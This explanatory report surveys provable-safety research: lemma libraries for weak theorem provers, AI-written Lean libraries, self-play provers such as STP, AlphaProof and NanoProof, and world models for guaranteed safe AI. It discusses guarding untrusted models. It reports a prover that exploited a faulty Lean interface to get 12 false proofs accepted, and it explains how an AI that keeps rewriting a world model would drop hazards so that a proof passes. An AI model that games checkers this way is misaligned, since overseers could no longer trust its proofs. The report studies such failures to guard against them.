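Extra attempts don't help a model that never produces the idea a proof needs, but a library may already contain that idea. Human experts or a strong model prove general lemmas once, and the kernel checks them. Weaker provers then need only short proofs that use the lemmas.

Suppose a prover has ten options at each step and only one is right. A thirty-step proof from the axioms is then one of $10^{30}$ possible sequences, too many to search. If library lemmas shorten the proof to three steps, there are only 1,000 sequences, and a kernel can easily check them all. A more skilled model that picks the right step 80% of the time would complete about one in 800 of the thirty-step proofs, but about half of the three-step ones.

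The library may take a lot of work to write, but if that work is $L$ and $n$ later proofs use the library, each proof's share is $L/n$. In a provable-safety scheme, builders could also run a strong, untrusted model under heavy guard while it writes the library, then shut it down and let a trusted model write the routine proofs.

### Storing the idea in a lemma

The tank with the slow pipe shows how a lemma can save a prover from needing an insight. Its proof depended on counting the water in the pipe as well as the water in the tank. A library could prove this once for a whole family of tanks. Let the tank hold $C$ litres, and let the controller send $a$ litres each minute that the level is at most $\theta$. Each portion takes $k$ minutes to arrive. If the pipe starts empty and the tank starts within its limit, it never overflows as long as

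$$\theta + (k+1)a \le C.$$

The pipe never holds more than $k$ portions. If the level is at most $\theta$, the next combined total in the tank and pipe is therefore at most $\theta + ka + a$, which is within the limit. If the level is above $\theta$, the controller sends nothing and the total cannot grow.

Suppose a new 100-litre tank has a threshold of 80 litres, portions of 4 litres and a delay of three minutes. A prover with this theorem only has to check that $80 + 4 \times 4 = 96$ is at most 100, which even a very weak model could do.

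### Which libraries exist

People review each contribution to Mathlib, the main library for Lean. In the presentation *Lean*, de Moura, who created the proof assistant, says Mathlib has more than 270,000 theorems and 750 contributors, and estimates that it needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to fully cover modern research mathematics. Adding those definitions would not be enough, because a definition is of little use until someone has proved the basic facts about it. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), about a famous theorem on three-dimensional spaces, reports that Mathlib lacked much of the geometric analysis the proof required.

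One way around such gaps is to assume published theorems without proving them in Lean. Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI provers, describes several of its 2026 results as verified "assuming existing literature". This carries some risk because published claims can be false. When the company's engineers formalized a published proof about finite groups, they found counterexamples to one of its assertions. Other proofs of the same theorem still hold, but a certificate that assumed the false assertion would have been worthless.

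In November 2026 Axiom Math announced a much larger library, a Lean version of the Stacks Project, which is an open reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, roughly seven times the size of Mathlib. The agents worked in parallel under a loose hierarchy and found many of their own tasks. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom Math said that people who wanted to check new algebraic geometry in Lean previously had little to build on, and that other agents can now extend the code.

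Axiom Math calls the result "a unified library for modern algebraic geometry". So far, the claim that it is unified and easy to build on rests on the company's own judgment. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026), an independent comparison of Lean libraries, left Stacks out because it was too resource-intensive to build and analyse.

Software verification has its own libraries. The xv6 proof relied on Iris, and CryptoProver started from a library of arithmetic facts about the curve that Signal's encryption uses. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, proposes that AI should assemble software only from modules that people have certified, each with an explicit contract. Enyedi cites seL4 and CompCert as evidence that full verification works for small critical components, but considers it too expensive for most modules. The fall in verification costs during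 2026 weakens that objection.

### Are AI-written libraries reusable?

Asher and Pellegrino compared Mathlib with two other libraries written by people and four written by AI. They counted inline claims, which are facts that a proof establishes along the way with Lean's `have` command, like the three claims in the earlier outline about $n(n+1)$. Other proofs can normally use a separate lemma, but not an inline claim. They also counted declarations (theorems, definitions and the like) marked private, which other files cannot use.

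| Library | Written by | Lines | Inline claims per theorem | Share of text in declarations used exactly once | Private declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | people | 2.4 million | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | people | 49,000 | 0.31 | 36% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | people | 207,000 | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 713,000 | 0.81 | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 6.5 million | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% |
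| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.8 million | 1.61 | 51% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 1.8 million | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% |

The AI-written libraries keep more of their facts where other proofs can't use them. In Meta's Atlas, most of the text belongs to declarations that the library uses exactly once. But FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti do about as well on this measure as PhysLib, so the gap in actual reuse is clear only for Atlas and CSLib Frontier.

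Some of the difference may come from a library's purpose. Mathlib's community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. But only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private, so purpose doesn't explain why AI systems hide so many results. Age might also explain some of the difference, since people have been reorganising Mathlib for years. Asher and Pellegrino did not test whether any of these differences make a library harder to use.

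*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of a theorem that Claude Code formalized, lists what a library needs besides valid proofs. The library's definitions must combine with one another, its theorems must be general enough, and users must be able to work with an object's properties without unpacking its definition.

Some signs suggest that AI-written code can meet this standard. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and its final proof uses about 29,500 of the roughly 30,300 theorems the agents proved. In TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says such work is now robust enough to build on, and points to the proof's many layers. But a strong model built all those layers within one project. However, the Poincaré project adapted some code from Tau Ceti, so at least one AI-written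 library has been useful elsewhere.

### Do provers reuse what they learn?

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes an early system that built its own library of lemmas as it worked. Its prover split each problem into lemmas, looked up similar ones in the library and wrote the proof in blocks. Its evolver made stored lemmas more general and tried to prove lemmas the prover had requested. Every newly verified lemma went into the library, which grew to more than 20,000 lemmas.

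*Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined the system's published logs and found almost no reuse. About 6% of the lemmas (1,233) reached the prover in the final step of a solution, and only one of those appeared in two solutions. A version that could not reuse lemmas did about as well on a subset of miniF2F. The system may instead have benefited from proposing helpful lemmas, which made the model plan, and from retrying lemmas that had failed.

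The prover could still have reused an old lemma more loosely, by copying part of it and editing it. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) looked for both kinds of reuse. It found that the prover did use lemmas, but there was evidence against its reusing them across problems in either way.

These results cast doubt on libraries that a model builds for itself while solving unrelated competition problems, which may share few lemmas. They are weak evidence against a library that experts have organised around a subject. Cheap models did well on Numina Fuse's textbook lemmas, each of which could build on earlier ones. This is consistent with libraries helping, but nobody tested the models without the earlier lemmas.

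The SorryDB runs of Gemini Flash 3 with and without library search came closer to a controlled comparison. But Gemini could use the library itself in both runs, so the small gain measures only the value of the search tool. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give a weak prover the same theorems with and without a good library and compare its results with those of a stronger prover that has no library.

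### Finding a lemma that fits

A large library also gives the prover more options at each step. If any of Mathlib's 270,000 theorems could be used at each step, a three-step proof would have about $2 \times 10^{16}$ possible sequences. This is far fewer than $10^{30}$ but still too many to try, so a weak prover needs a search tool that narrows the options to a handful.

DAPLab (2026) reports that early attempts by strong agents to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of their progress and repeated one another's work. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which and lets agents search for existing results in ordinary language. A weaker prover would probably need at least as much help.

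A library may also state the needed lemma using unsuitable definitions. *Schemes in Lean* (2021) describes three attempts to define a scheme, the basic object of modern algebraic geometry. The project abandoned the first. The second was usable but needed separate definitions of a related object, the sheaf, for sets, groups and rings. The third replaced these with one general definition, using more abstract mathematics.

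In *Formalization of QFT?*, the mathematician Peter Woit makes a similar complaint about a formal proof of a standard result in quantum field theory. He thinks its definition fits only one simple kind of field and excludes the ones that matter in fundamental physics. The tank theorem is limited in the same way, because it doesn't cover a tank with two pumps. Generalising it could take as much insight as the original proof.

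Libraries also need maintenance, because a change in Mathlib can break the projects that depend on it. Ten of the 44 libraries in FormalFrontier did not build completely when Asher and Pellegrino tried them. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive in which an AI agent moves the code to each new version of Mathlib and fixes the errors. The archive now holds 406 projects and almost 15 million lines. Repairing proofs this way is fairly safe as long as the agents don't change the definitions or theorem statements.

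### When a shared definition is wrong

Suppose the tank library defined "never overflows" to mean that the level is at most 100 litres at the start of every hour. Every theorem about this definition could be valid, yet any tank whose builders used the library could get a certificate even if it overflowed at ten past the hour.

In ordinary software, a fault in a shared component can affect many other programs. Enyedi cites XZ Utils, a set of compression tools in which an attacker planted a backdoor after gaining the maintainers' trust. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depended on the tools, directly or indirectly.

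Wide use can also expose a bad definition, for example when someone cannot prove a fact that ought to follow from it. But this works poorly for definitions that are too weak. The hourly definition makes safety theorems easier to prove, so nobody would get stuck on a proof. To catch the error, someone would have to try to prove that a tank overflowing at ten past the hour violates the definition.

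In recent projects, people or other models have done such checks. For *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), people chose the definitions and agents wrote all the Lean code. Several AI models then reviewed every main result, and the team narrowed any overstated claims. The agents also kept a log of approaches that turned out to be false, vacuous or circular. *Paper2Lean* (2026) presents a system that formalizes whole research papers, and its team corrected the output by hand before releasing 110,910 lines. Such reviews are more practical for a shared library than for separate projects, because one careful check of a definition benefits everyone who uses it.

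### What recurs from one safety proof to the next

Many safety proofs need the same rules for reasoning about programs, the same description of a processor and the same facts about arithmetic and probability. Proofs about machine learning also share foundations. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes ArtificialTheorems, a Lean library that includes a proof that stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, converges under suitable conditions.

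Each system usually needs a new specification, a new model of its surroundings and new invariants for its design. For a power grid, a library would supply the laws of electricity, but someone would still have to describe that particular grid's layout, how often its parts fail and which outages are acceptable.

The seL4 team estimated that, with the tools and libraries already built, a similar proof would take less than a third of the original effort, which gives a rough idea of how much a library can save. But the remaining work would include new invariants, which were the largest part of the work specific to seL4. A weak model with a good library could therefore still fail at the parts that need the most insight.

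Builders can reduce the amount of new proof work by choosing a design that existing theorems already cover. An engineer who could use either one pump or two might choose one because the library has a theorem about single-pump systems. The HACMS team made a similar choice when it wrote much of its quadcopter's code in a restricted language. This approach limits design choices, which builders can probably accept more easily for a pump controller than for a general-purpose AI.

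## Can a prover be trained without knowledge of the world?

Instead of giving a weak prover a library, developers might train a strong prover on mathematics alone. Its training data would include nothing about computer networks, viruses or people, so it would lack much of the knowledge that a serious attack requires, and people might trust it for that reason. But frontier models are trained on a large part of the internet before they learn to prove anything, and it isn't obvious that a model can skip this step.

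### Proof as a board game

In Go, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a player needs no facts about the world outside the board. Proof assistants work in much the same way. The position is the list of goals still to prove, a move is a proof step, the player wins when no goals remain, and the kernel enforces the rules. Names don't affect whether a proof is valid, so the tank proof would still check if someone renamed the water level `x17`. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) uses this in training by randomly renaming the assumptions in its example proofs, which gives the model several versions of the same step to practise on.

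AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, became better than any human at Go and chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) tried to do the same for mathematics in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*. They point out that every game of Go starts from an empty board, while a proof starts from a statement, and the rules of logic don't determine which statement to try. Most statements written at random are false or too obvious to teach a prover anything.

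A Go program that plays itself has an opponent of its own strength, so the games get harder as it improves. Provers have no opponent, and in the systems analysed in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), the part that poses problems cooperates with the part that solves them. If the solver succeeds at everything, the problems may be too easy, so the designer has to keep them hard enough.

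### How the self-play loop works

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) describes such a loop. One language model plays two roles, a conjecturer that writes new statements and a prover that tries to prove them.

The conjecturer starts from a theorem that the system has already proved, together with its proof and one lemma from that proof. One such theorem was $1 + x^2 \le (1+x)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. From this the conjecturer produced a harder relative, $(1+x)^{2n} \ge 1 + x^n$ for every whole number $n \ge 1$. The prover then makes 32 attempts at each conjecture, and Lean checks them all. This gives an estimate of how hard the conjecture $c$ is for the current prover:

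$$\hat P(c) = \frac{\text{correct proofs of } c}{\text{attempts at } c}.$$

The prover trains on its correct proofs, except those of statements it can prove at least half the time. The conjecturer trains only on conjectures that the prover proved in one to eight of 32 attempts ($0 < \hat P(c) \le 1/4$). Then the loop starts again. As the prover improves, it proves conjectures in twenty of 32 attempts that it once proved in only five. The conjecturer no longer trains on these, so it learns to write harder ones.

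In expert iteration, the usual method, a prover attempts a fixed set of problems and trains on its successes. Once it has solved the easy ones, it has almost nothing left to learn from. The loop gives it more to learn from. At one point in an experiment with Isabelle, 2.5 million attempts at 79,000 unsolved problems yielded only 131 correct proofs, so the prover solved fewer than 0.2% of those problems, but it proved at least 47% of the conjectures.

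### Minimo and the axioms

Minimo, built by Poesia and colleagues, comes closest to AlphaZero. It starts with a randomly initialised model and the axioms of one subject (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory). An untrained model would write gibberish conjectures, so a program restricts it to symbols that could legally come next. The conjectures are therefore always well formed, though at first the system could prove only 10–20% of them.

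Minimo also learns from failed proof searches. Suppose it tries to prove that $2 + 1 = 0$. The search fails, but along the way it may prove that $2 + 1 = 3$. Poesia and colleagues relabel the attempt as a successful proof of that statement and use it to train both the conjecturer and the prover. One search can supply hundreds of true statements this way.

The experiments were small, with five rounds of 200 conjectures in each subject and at most 1,000 search steps per conjecture, or a million steps per subject. Minimo's longest proofs grew from 5 steps to 11 in logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. It also got better at proving theorems it had never trained on, 35 from a logic textbook and ten from a game that teaches beginners to use Lean. Only the final version could prove that $(n+1) + m = (n+m) + 1$ for all whole numbers, which requires induction on the right variable. So a model can learn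 to prove theorems from axioms alone, but Minimo reached only the level of a beginner's exercise.

### AlphaGeometry and random diagrams

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry reached a much higher level in one narrow subject. It pairs a language model with a deduction engine, a conventional program that applies the rules of geometry until nothing new follows. Some problems need a point that isn't in the diagram, and the language model is used only to suggest such points. For example, to prove that a triangle with equal sides $AB$ and $AC$ has equal angles at $B$ and $C$, one can add the midpoint $D$ of $BC$. The triangles $ABD$ and $ACD$ then have matching sides, so their angles match too.

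In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained this model from scratch, without human proofs. They generated nearly a billion random sets of premises and had the engine deduce whatever followed. For each conclusion, a program traced which premises the proof had used. If the proof relied on a point that the conclusion didn't involve, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced more than 100 million distinct theorems, about 9% of which had such points. Unlike STP and Minimo, AlphaGeometry had no loop that adjusted the difficulty of the problems.

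The engine alone solved 14 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. It solved 15 when GPT-4 suggested the extra points to add to the diagrams, and 25 when AlphaGeometry's own model did. Training on random diagrams helped far more on this task than GPT-4's training on a vast amount of general text. A current frontier model would probably do much better than GPT-4 did.

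The team also gave the engine a set of human-written hints and ran it on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half, to match AlphaGeometry's computation. This version solved 18 problems. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 when the team cut its training data to a fifth, and also solved 21 in a separate test that cut its search to under 2% of the full budget.

Geometry suits this method unusually well because a fast engine can find most of what follows from a random diagram, but AlphaGeometry's formal language could still express only 75% of the olympiad's geometry problems, leaving out those on combinatorial geometry. Applying the method to software would require an engine that finds the invariants of random programs, and finding invariants is often the hardest part of verifying a program.

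### STP and AlphaProof

Dong and Ma built the main version of STP on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a prover based on a pretrained language model, rather than starting from nothing. In 48 rounds, the system wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, totaling 51.3 billion tokens. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 problems translated from ordinary mathematical language, while the best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.2%. It solved 65.0% of miniF2F with 3,200 attempts per problem, up from 53.3% for the model it started from. But it solved only eight of 644 PutnamBench problems, and later provers soon surpassed it.

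AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025, relies on people for its problems but not for its proofs. According to *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a set of class slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, DeepMind began with about a million problems in ordinary language and turned them into 80 million formal ones, many of them variations on one another. Nature Asia (2025) also gives 80 million. AlphaProof then learned to prove these statements by reinforcement learning, using a tree search guided by its own model. Each step in a proof carried a penalty, so shorter proofs scored higher.

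If ordinary search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can keep learning while it works on that problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) calls this test-time reinforcement learning. AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem, trains on them, and returns to the original with a model adapted to it, much as a mathematician might try special cases first.

AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, a result that Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal. Human contestants have nine hours, but the two systems needed several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). Nature Asia reports that the *Nature* paper also acknowledges AlphaProof's limitations on other kinds of difficult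 problem.

For AlphaProof's training, Kripner and Straka list 100,000 TPU-days for translating the problems (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), 80,000 for reinforcement learning, and 500 more for each problem on which it used test-time learning. Base training, the stage in which a model usually learns to predict text, took only 10 TPU-days. The prover must therefore have learned most of its skill from practising proofs rather than from reading. However, more than half of the training computation was used to turn human mathematics into problems it could practise on.

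### Do self-made problems stay useful?

A system that writes its own problems can drift towards ones that are easy, or hard for uninteresting reasons. When Poesia and colleagues turned off Minimo's relabelling of failed attempts, its conjectures became steadily easier for it to prove and stayed easy. With relabelling, they remained difficult, but mostly because they grew longer. In group theory, where $e$ is the element that changes nothing, the hardest conjecture in the last round was that if $e = (g^{-1})^2$ then $e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$. The proof takes nine steps, but mathematicians would have no use for the theorem.

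Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a library. Minimo starts every proof from the axioms and can't reuse what it has proved, so it can't build up new concepts.

Dong and Ma use filters to reduce the drift. They discard the 20% of candidate conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to the length of their statements, since these tend to be complicated without being deep. They also give more weight to conjectures that resemble unsolved problems written by people, so that the conjecturer covers algebra, number theory and calculus instead of concentrating on one topic. This weighting works only because people supplied the problems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures still tend to concentrate on particular topics despite the varied starting theorems.

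Odd problems can still be good practice. One of STP's conjectures was that dividing $x^n - 1$ by $x - 1$ leaves a remainder of at most 1. No textbook would include this, because the remainder is always 0, but proving it takes the same algebra as proving a better statement. When Dong and Ma added the proved conjectures to the final training data, the model solved about 2–3 percentage points more of the problems in two outside tests. Minimo also improved on textbook theorems, which is further evidence that practice on self-made problems helps with human ones, at least within the same subject.

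Pu, Weng and colleagues argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the stability of self-play in language models depends on the rule that decides which problems enter the training data and on the reward for solving them. In formal proof, the kernel makes the reward unusually reliable, but only if the training program uses it. An early version of the interface between NanoProof and Lean did not run the kernel after each step, and the prover found 12 false proofs that the interface accepted. The prover had one billion parameters and was trained on little besides mathematics and code, so a prover evidently needs no knowledge of the world to exploit a faulty checker. Kripner and Straka fixed the fault and checked every final proof separately in Lean.

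The more serious worry for provable safety is that all these systems were trained on mathematics, and a prover that is good at olympiad inequalities may be bad at proving that an operating system never leaks memory. Developers could start the loop from theorems about programs instead, and have the conjecturer vary the code as well as the statement. But arbitrary facts about arbitrary programs could be as useless as Minimo's facts about $e$, so developers would probably still need a large collection of real software to guide the conjecturer.

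### Where human language comes in

People write their requirements in ordinary language, and a prover trained without any cannot interpret them. It can still search for proofs, because the statements it is given are already formal. People translated the 2024 olympiad problems into a formal language by hand for AlphaProof, and AlphaGeometry's 30 test problems were also formal. A provable-safety scheme would need people or a separate model to interpret the requirements, but they could write the specification in Lean and give the prover only that.

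Training is harder to separate from language. AlphaProof's 80 million problems were translated into Lean from human mathematics, and a program that translates prose has to understand it. STP's LeanWorkbook problems came from the same kind of translation, with many errors. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved problems by hand and found that 16 were accurate translations but only seven were provable. The others were often unprovable because the original problem had left out an assumption.

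The errors do limited harm, however. A false or garbled statement wastes the prover's time, but the kernel won't accept a proof of it, so the prover can't learn a wrong proof from it. Developers could therefore have a frontier model translate problems under guard, much as it might write a library, then train a new prover on the formal statements alone. This would expose the prover to much less of the frontier model's output than distillation would.

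Leaving out language could also make a prover less skilled. If a piece of code has a variable called `free_list`, a model trained on text about operating systems can guess an invariant from the name, such as that the list contains only unused memory. A prover without this training has to find the invariant from the code's structure alone. None of these experiments measured how much such names help.

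### How far behind are provers without general text?

NanoProof is the nearest thing to a modern Lean prover trained without general text. Kripner and Straka trained a model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. They trained it further by having it try to prove about 97,000 formal statements that others had translated from ordinary mathematics. The text includes plenty of English, so the model has some knowledge of the world, but it was trained on far less text than any frontier model.

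The table compares its miniF2F score with those of provers that started from pretrained language models. All the scores except STP's come from Kripner and Straka.

| Prover | Starting point | miniF2F score |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | untrained model, then mathematics and code | 50.8% (16 attempts) |
| STP | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 65.0% (3,200 attempts) |
| BFS-Prover | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.0% |
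| Goedel-Prover-V2 | pretrained language model | 88.1% (32 attempts) |
| Seed-Prover | pretrained language model | 99.6% |

NanoProof scores almost 49 percentage points below the best score, and the gap is wider on harder problems. Kripner and Straka write that it isn't at the level needed for PutnamBench, which no longer challenges the best provers. NanoProof is even further from producing the proofs about real software that general-purpose models wrote in 2026.

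General text explains only part of this gap, because NanoProof also used very little computation. Its supervised training took 16 hours on four graphics processors, and its reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four others. Kripner and Straka roughly estimate that AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much computation in total, and that pretraining BFS-Prover's base model alone took about 2,000 times as much. NanoProof did better than two earlier systems of the same type, HyperTree Proof Search and ABEL, which used roughly 90 and 7 times as much computation, respectively. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with this kind of search could match large language models given equal computation.

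AlphaProof is the best evidence that much of the gap could close, since its prover reached olympiad level with very little base training. But it used a vast number of translated problems and, for each hard problem, more than a year of a single chip's time. A direct test would be to give a prover like NanoProof a budget like AlphaProof's, keep general text out of its training, and test it on proofs about software.

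## Does building a formal world model take frontier-level scientific judgment?

A prover trained only on mathematics could prove that a tank never overflows, but only after someone had written a world model of the tank. Writing one for a real system takes knowledge that such a prover doesn't have. No kernel can reject a bad world model, so people can't have a weak AI make thousands of attempts until one passes.

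### Why retrying makes models worse

Suppose the tank is open and up to $\rho$ litres of rain can fall into it each minute. An accurate model is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + u_t - d_t + r_t, \qquad 0 \le r_t \le \rho.$$

In this model, the tank overflows if it rains for long enough while nobody draws water, even with the pump off. The safety theorem is now false, so no prover can prove it. If the model leaves out the rain, the old proof still works, so an AI that keeps rewriting the model until the kernel accepts a safety proof will tend to drop the rain. Retrying is harmless in proof search because the statement stays fixed, but when the AI can also change the model, retrying favours models that omit hazards.

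A model doesn't have to be exact to support a safety proof. Let $F(x,u)$ be the set of states that the model allows after action $u$ in state $x$. The model is a sound overapproximation if the real next state always belongs to this set. In that case, if every sequence of states that the model allows is safe, the real system is safe too. A model that allows too many states is less useful, because it may make the proof impossible. If the set omits a state that the real system can enter next, the proof can be valid and the system still unsafe. The proof checker's kernel can't detect this omission, because which states can really come next depends on physical facts, such as the pipes and the weather.

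One safe way to use an AI whose judgment people don't trust is to have it suggest hazards to add to the world model. A proof that covers extra possibilities still covers the original ones, so people can add any hazard the AI suggests without first checking that it is real. They need to be careful when the AI suggests removing one. This method doesn't help with hazards that nobody thinks of, and adding too many imaginary ones makes it impossible to prove anything useful.

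### Partial checks on a model

The most obvious check is to compare a world model's predictions with new data. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how this can fail. A language model wrote the rules of a board game as a Python program, which a conventional search program used to plan moves. The acceptance test compares such a program with the real game on randomly played games. One rule, which settles some games by counting the remaining pieces, decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

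A program without this rule could pass the test with 100% accuracy. It also agreed with the real game on at least 98% of the states the planner visited. But in 4,800 games against a planner with the correct rules, a hand-built equivalent of the faulty program scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for the correct program against itself.

If a rule comes up in 2.5% of random games, it takes 119 games to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the same arithmetic as for repeated proof attempts. For a hazard that occurs on one day in a million, the same chance would require about three million days of records, or more than 8,000 years.

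A planner can also steer towards states that random tests almost never reach. Aguilar Martín built a second game, Beacon, to show this. A deliberately faulty program passed the test with no errors in 8,156 checks, then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a trusted reference player exposed four errors. This fix was easy, but it required a correct copy of the game for comparison, and nobody has a correct copy of a power grid and its weather.

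Builders can also compare a model with a more detailed simulation, or with several independent ones, as the xv6 project did with an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated chip. This catches mistakes in the simplified model, but not hazards that every simulation leaves out. Experts can look for those hazards by reading the model, if it is readable. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, compares two kinds of model. Models stored in a neural network's parameters can be very accurate but are hard to verify. People can inspect and reuse models written as code, but someone has to write a new one for each environment.

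Once the system is running, a monitor can compare what happens with what the model allows, and hand control to a simpler backup if they differ. Nora Ammann describes one such design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. An advanced controller may act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety. Builders then need to predict only a couple of steps ahead, which requires much less of the model. In the tank example, a monitor would detect the level rising with the pump off, which is impossible in a model that omits rain, and could open a drain. This works only if the tank has a drain and the backup's own model is also right.

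Short horizons also help because the model has fewer chances to be wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a guarantee proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million per minute, that bound is 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. Someone still has to estimate $\epsilon$, which takes much the same judgment as writing the model.

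### From processors to people

A processor's instruction set is among the easiest things to model, because engineers designed it and wrote down what each instruction should do. Model builders can also run millions of test instructions on real chips. Even so, the xv6 project found a bug in the formal description of RISC-V. Most of the remaining judgment concerns the hardware's physical behavior, which the instruction set doesn't describe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

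A power grid also has well-established theory. Its frequency $f$ changes according to

$$\frac{2H}{f_0}\,\frac{df}{dt} = P_{\text{gen}} - P_{\text{load}},$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $H$ measures the energy stored in the spinning generators, in seconds of full output, and the powers are fractions of the grid's capacity. If $H$ is 4 seconds and a 50-hertz grid suddenly loses 5% of its supply, the frequency starts to fall by about 0.3 hertz per second.

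Determining which failures can happen together is harder. Suppose each of two power lines fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both lines fail on one day in a million. But if half of each line's failures come from storms that bring down both, they fail together on about one day in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. The equation is the same in both cases, so the modeller has to know whether the same storms can hit both lines, for example because they cross the same valley.

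A drug plant that grows cells in a tank is somewhat harder to model. Conservation of mass limits what can come out of the tank, but the cells' growth rate comes from measurements on a particular strain under particular conditions. The modeller has to decide how far those measurements still apply if the temperature drifts, the cells mutate or bacteria get in.

Epidemics have useful equations too, but data often can't settle which version is right. In a standard model, $I$ people are infected and $S$ of the population $N$ can still catch the disease:

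$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \gamma I.$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate at which each infected person infects others at the start, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which people recover. At first almost everyone can catch the disease, so infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - \gamma$. One modeller might choose $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ per day, and another $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. Both models predict that cases double every three and a half days, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But if nothing slows the epidemic, the first predicts that about 94% of people will eventually catch the disease, and the second about 68%.

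An experienced epidemiologist would ask how long people stay infectious, since the first model implies ten days and the second about three. Measuring this would distinguish the two models, but the transmission rate $\beta$ also changes when frightened people stay at home, by an amount that can't be measured beforehand.

Human behaviour has no comparable equation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doubts that a model of it could be both readable and very accurate, and says such a model would amount to a general AI. It suggests modelling people nondeterministically, by listing everything they might do and proving safety for every case, without estimating how likely each one is. The tank model already treats its users this way.

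That works because the controller can keep the tank from overflowing whatever the users do. A chatbot can't guarantee safety in the same way. If its world model lets readers respond to a message in any way, some responses will be harmful, so no message is provably safe. If the model rules out some responses, justifying that requires a theory of psychology that nobody has. Ammann, who defends the approach, agrees that it doesn't suit chatbots.

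### Who would write the models?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the AI's training |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with AI, that experts have fully audited |
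| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A single system can mix levels, with a stronger model of its machinery than of the people around it. At level 3, the AI can be fairly weak as long as the experts are good and the model is short enough for them to read. Level 2 depends much more on the AI's own scientific judgment. Level 4 would need enormous computation, as well as facts that can't be derived from the laws of physics, such as which valves a particular plant has.

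Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper, has proposed a version of level 2. An AI would keep many theories $T$ and learn how probable each is given the data $D$, written $P(T \mid D)$. Suppose the risk of an action is 0.01% under a theory with 90% probability and 20% under a rival with 10% probability. The average risk is then about 2%, so the AI should be cautious even though the action is safe under the most probable theory. Bengio has since developed the idea into Scientist AI (2025), a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

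Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, so the proposal approximates them with neural networks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says the approximation should get closer to the right answer as the network gets larger and trains for longer. In practice, the AI can give weight only to theories it can generate. If it never considers that a storm could bring down both power lines, its average will leave that risk out. This approach therefore seems to need a very capable AI, though its training would give it no reason to act in the world.

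The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is working on the languages in which people and AI write models. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann explains that engineers already have many such languages, including differential equations for continuous change and Petri nets for processes that run in parallel. A model of a real grid needs several of these at once, because the grid involves software, physics, chance and sometimes a neural network. ARIA wants a common mathematical foundation for combining them. The foundation should also represent uncertainty both when the odds are known and when nobody can state them.

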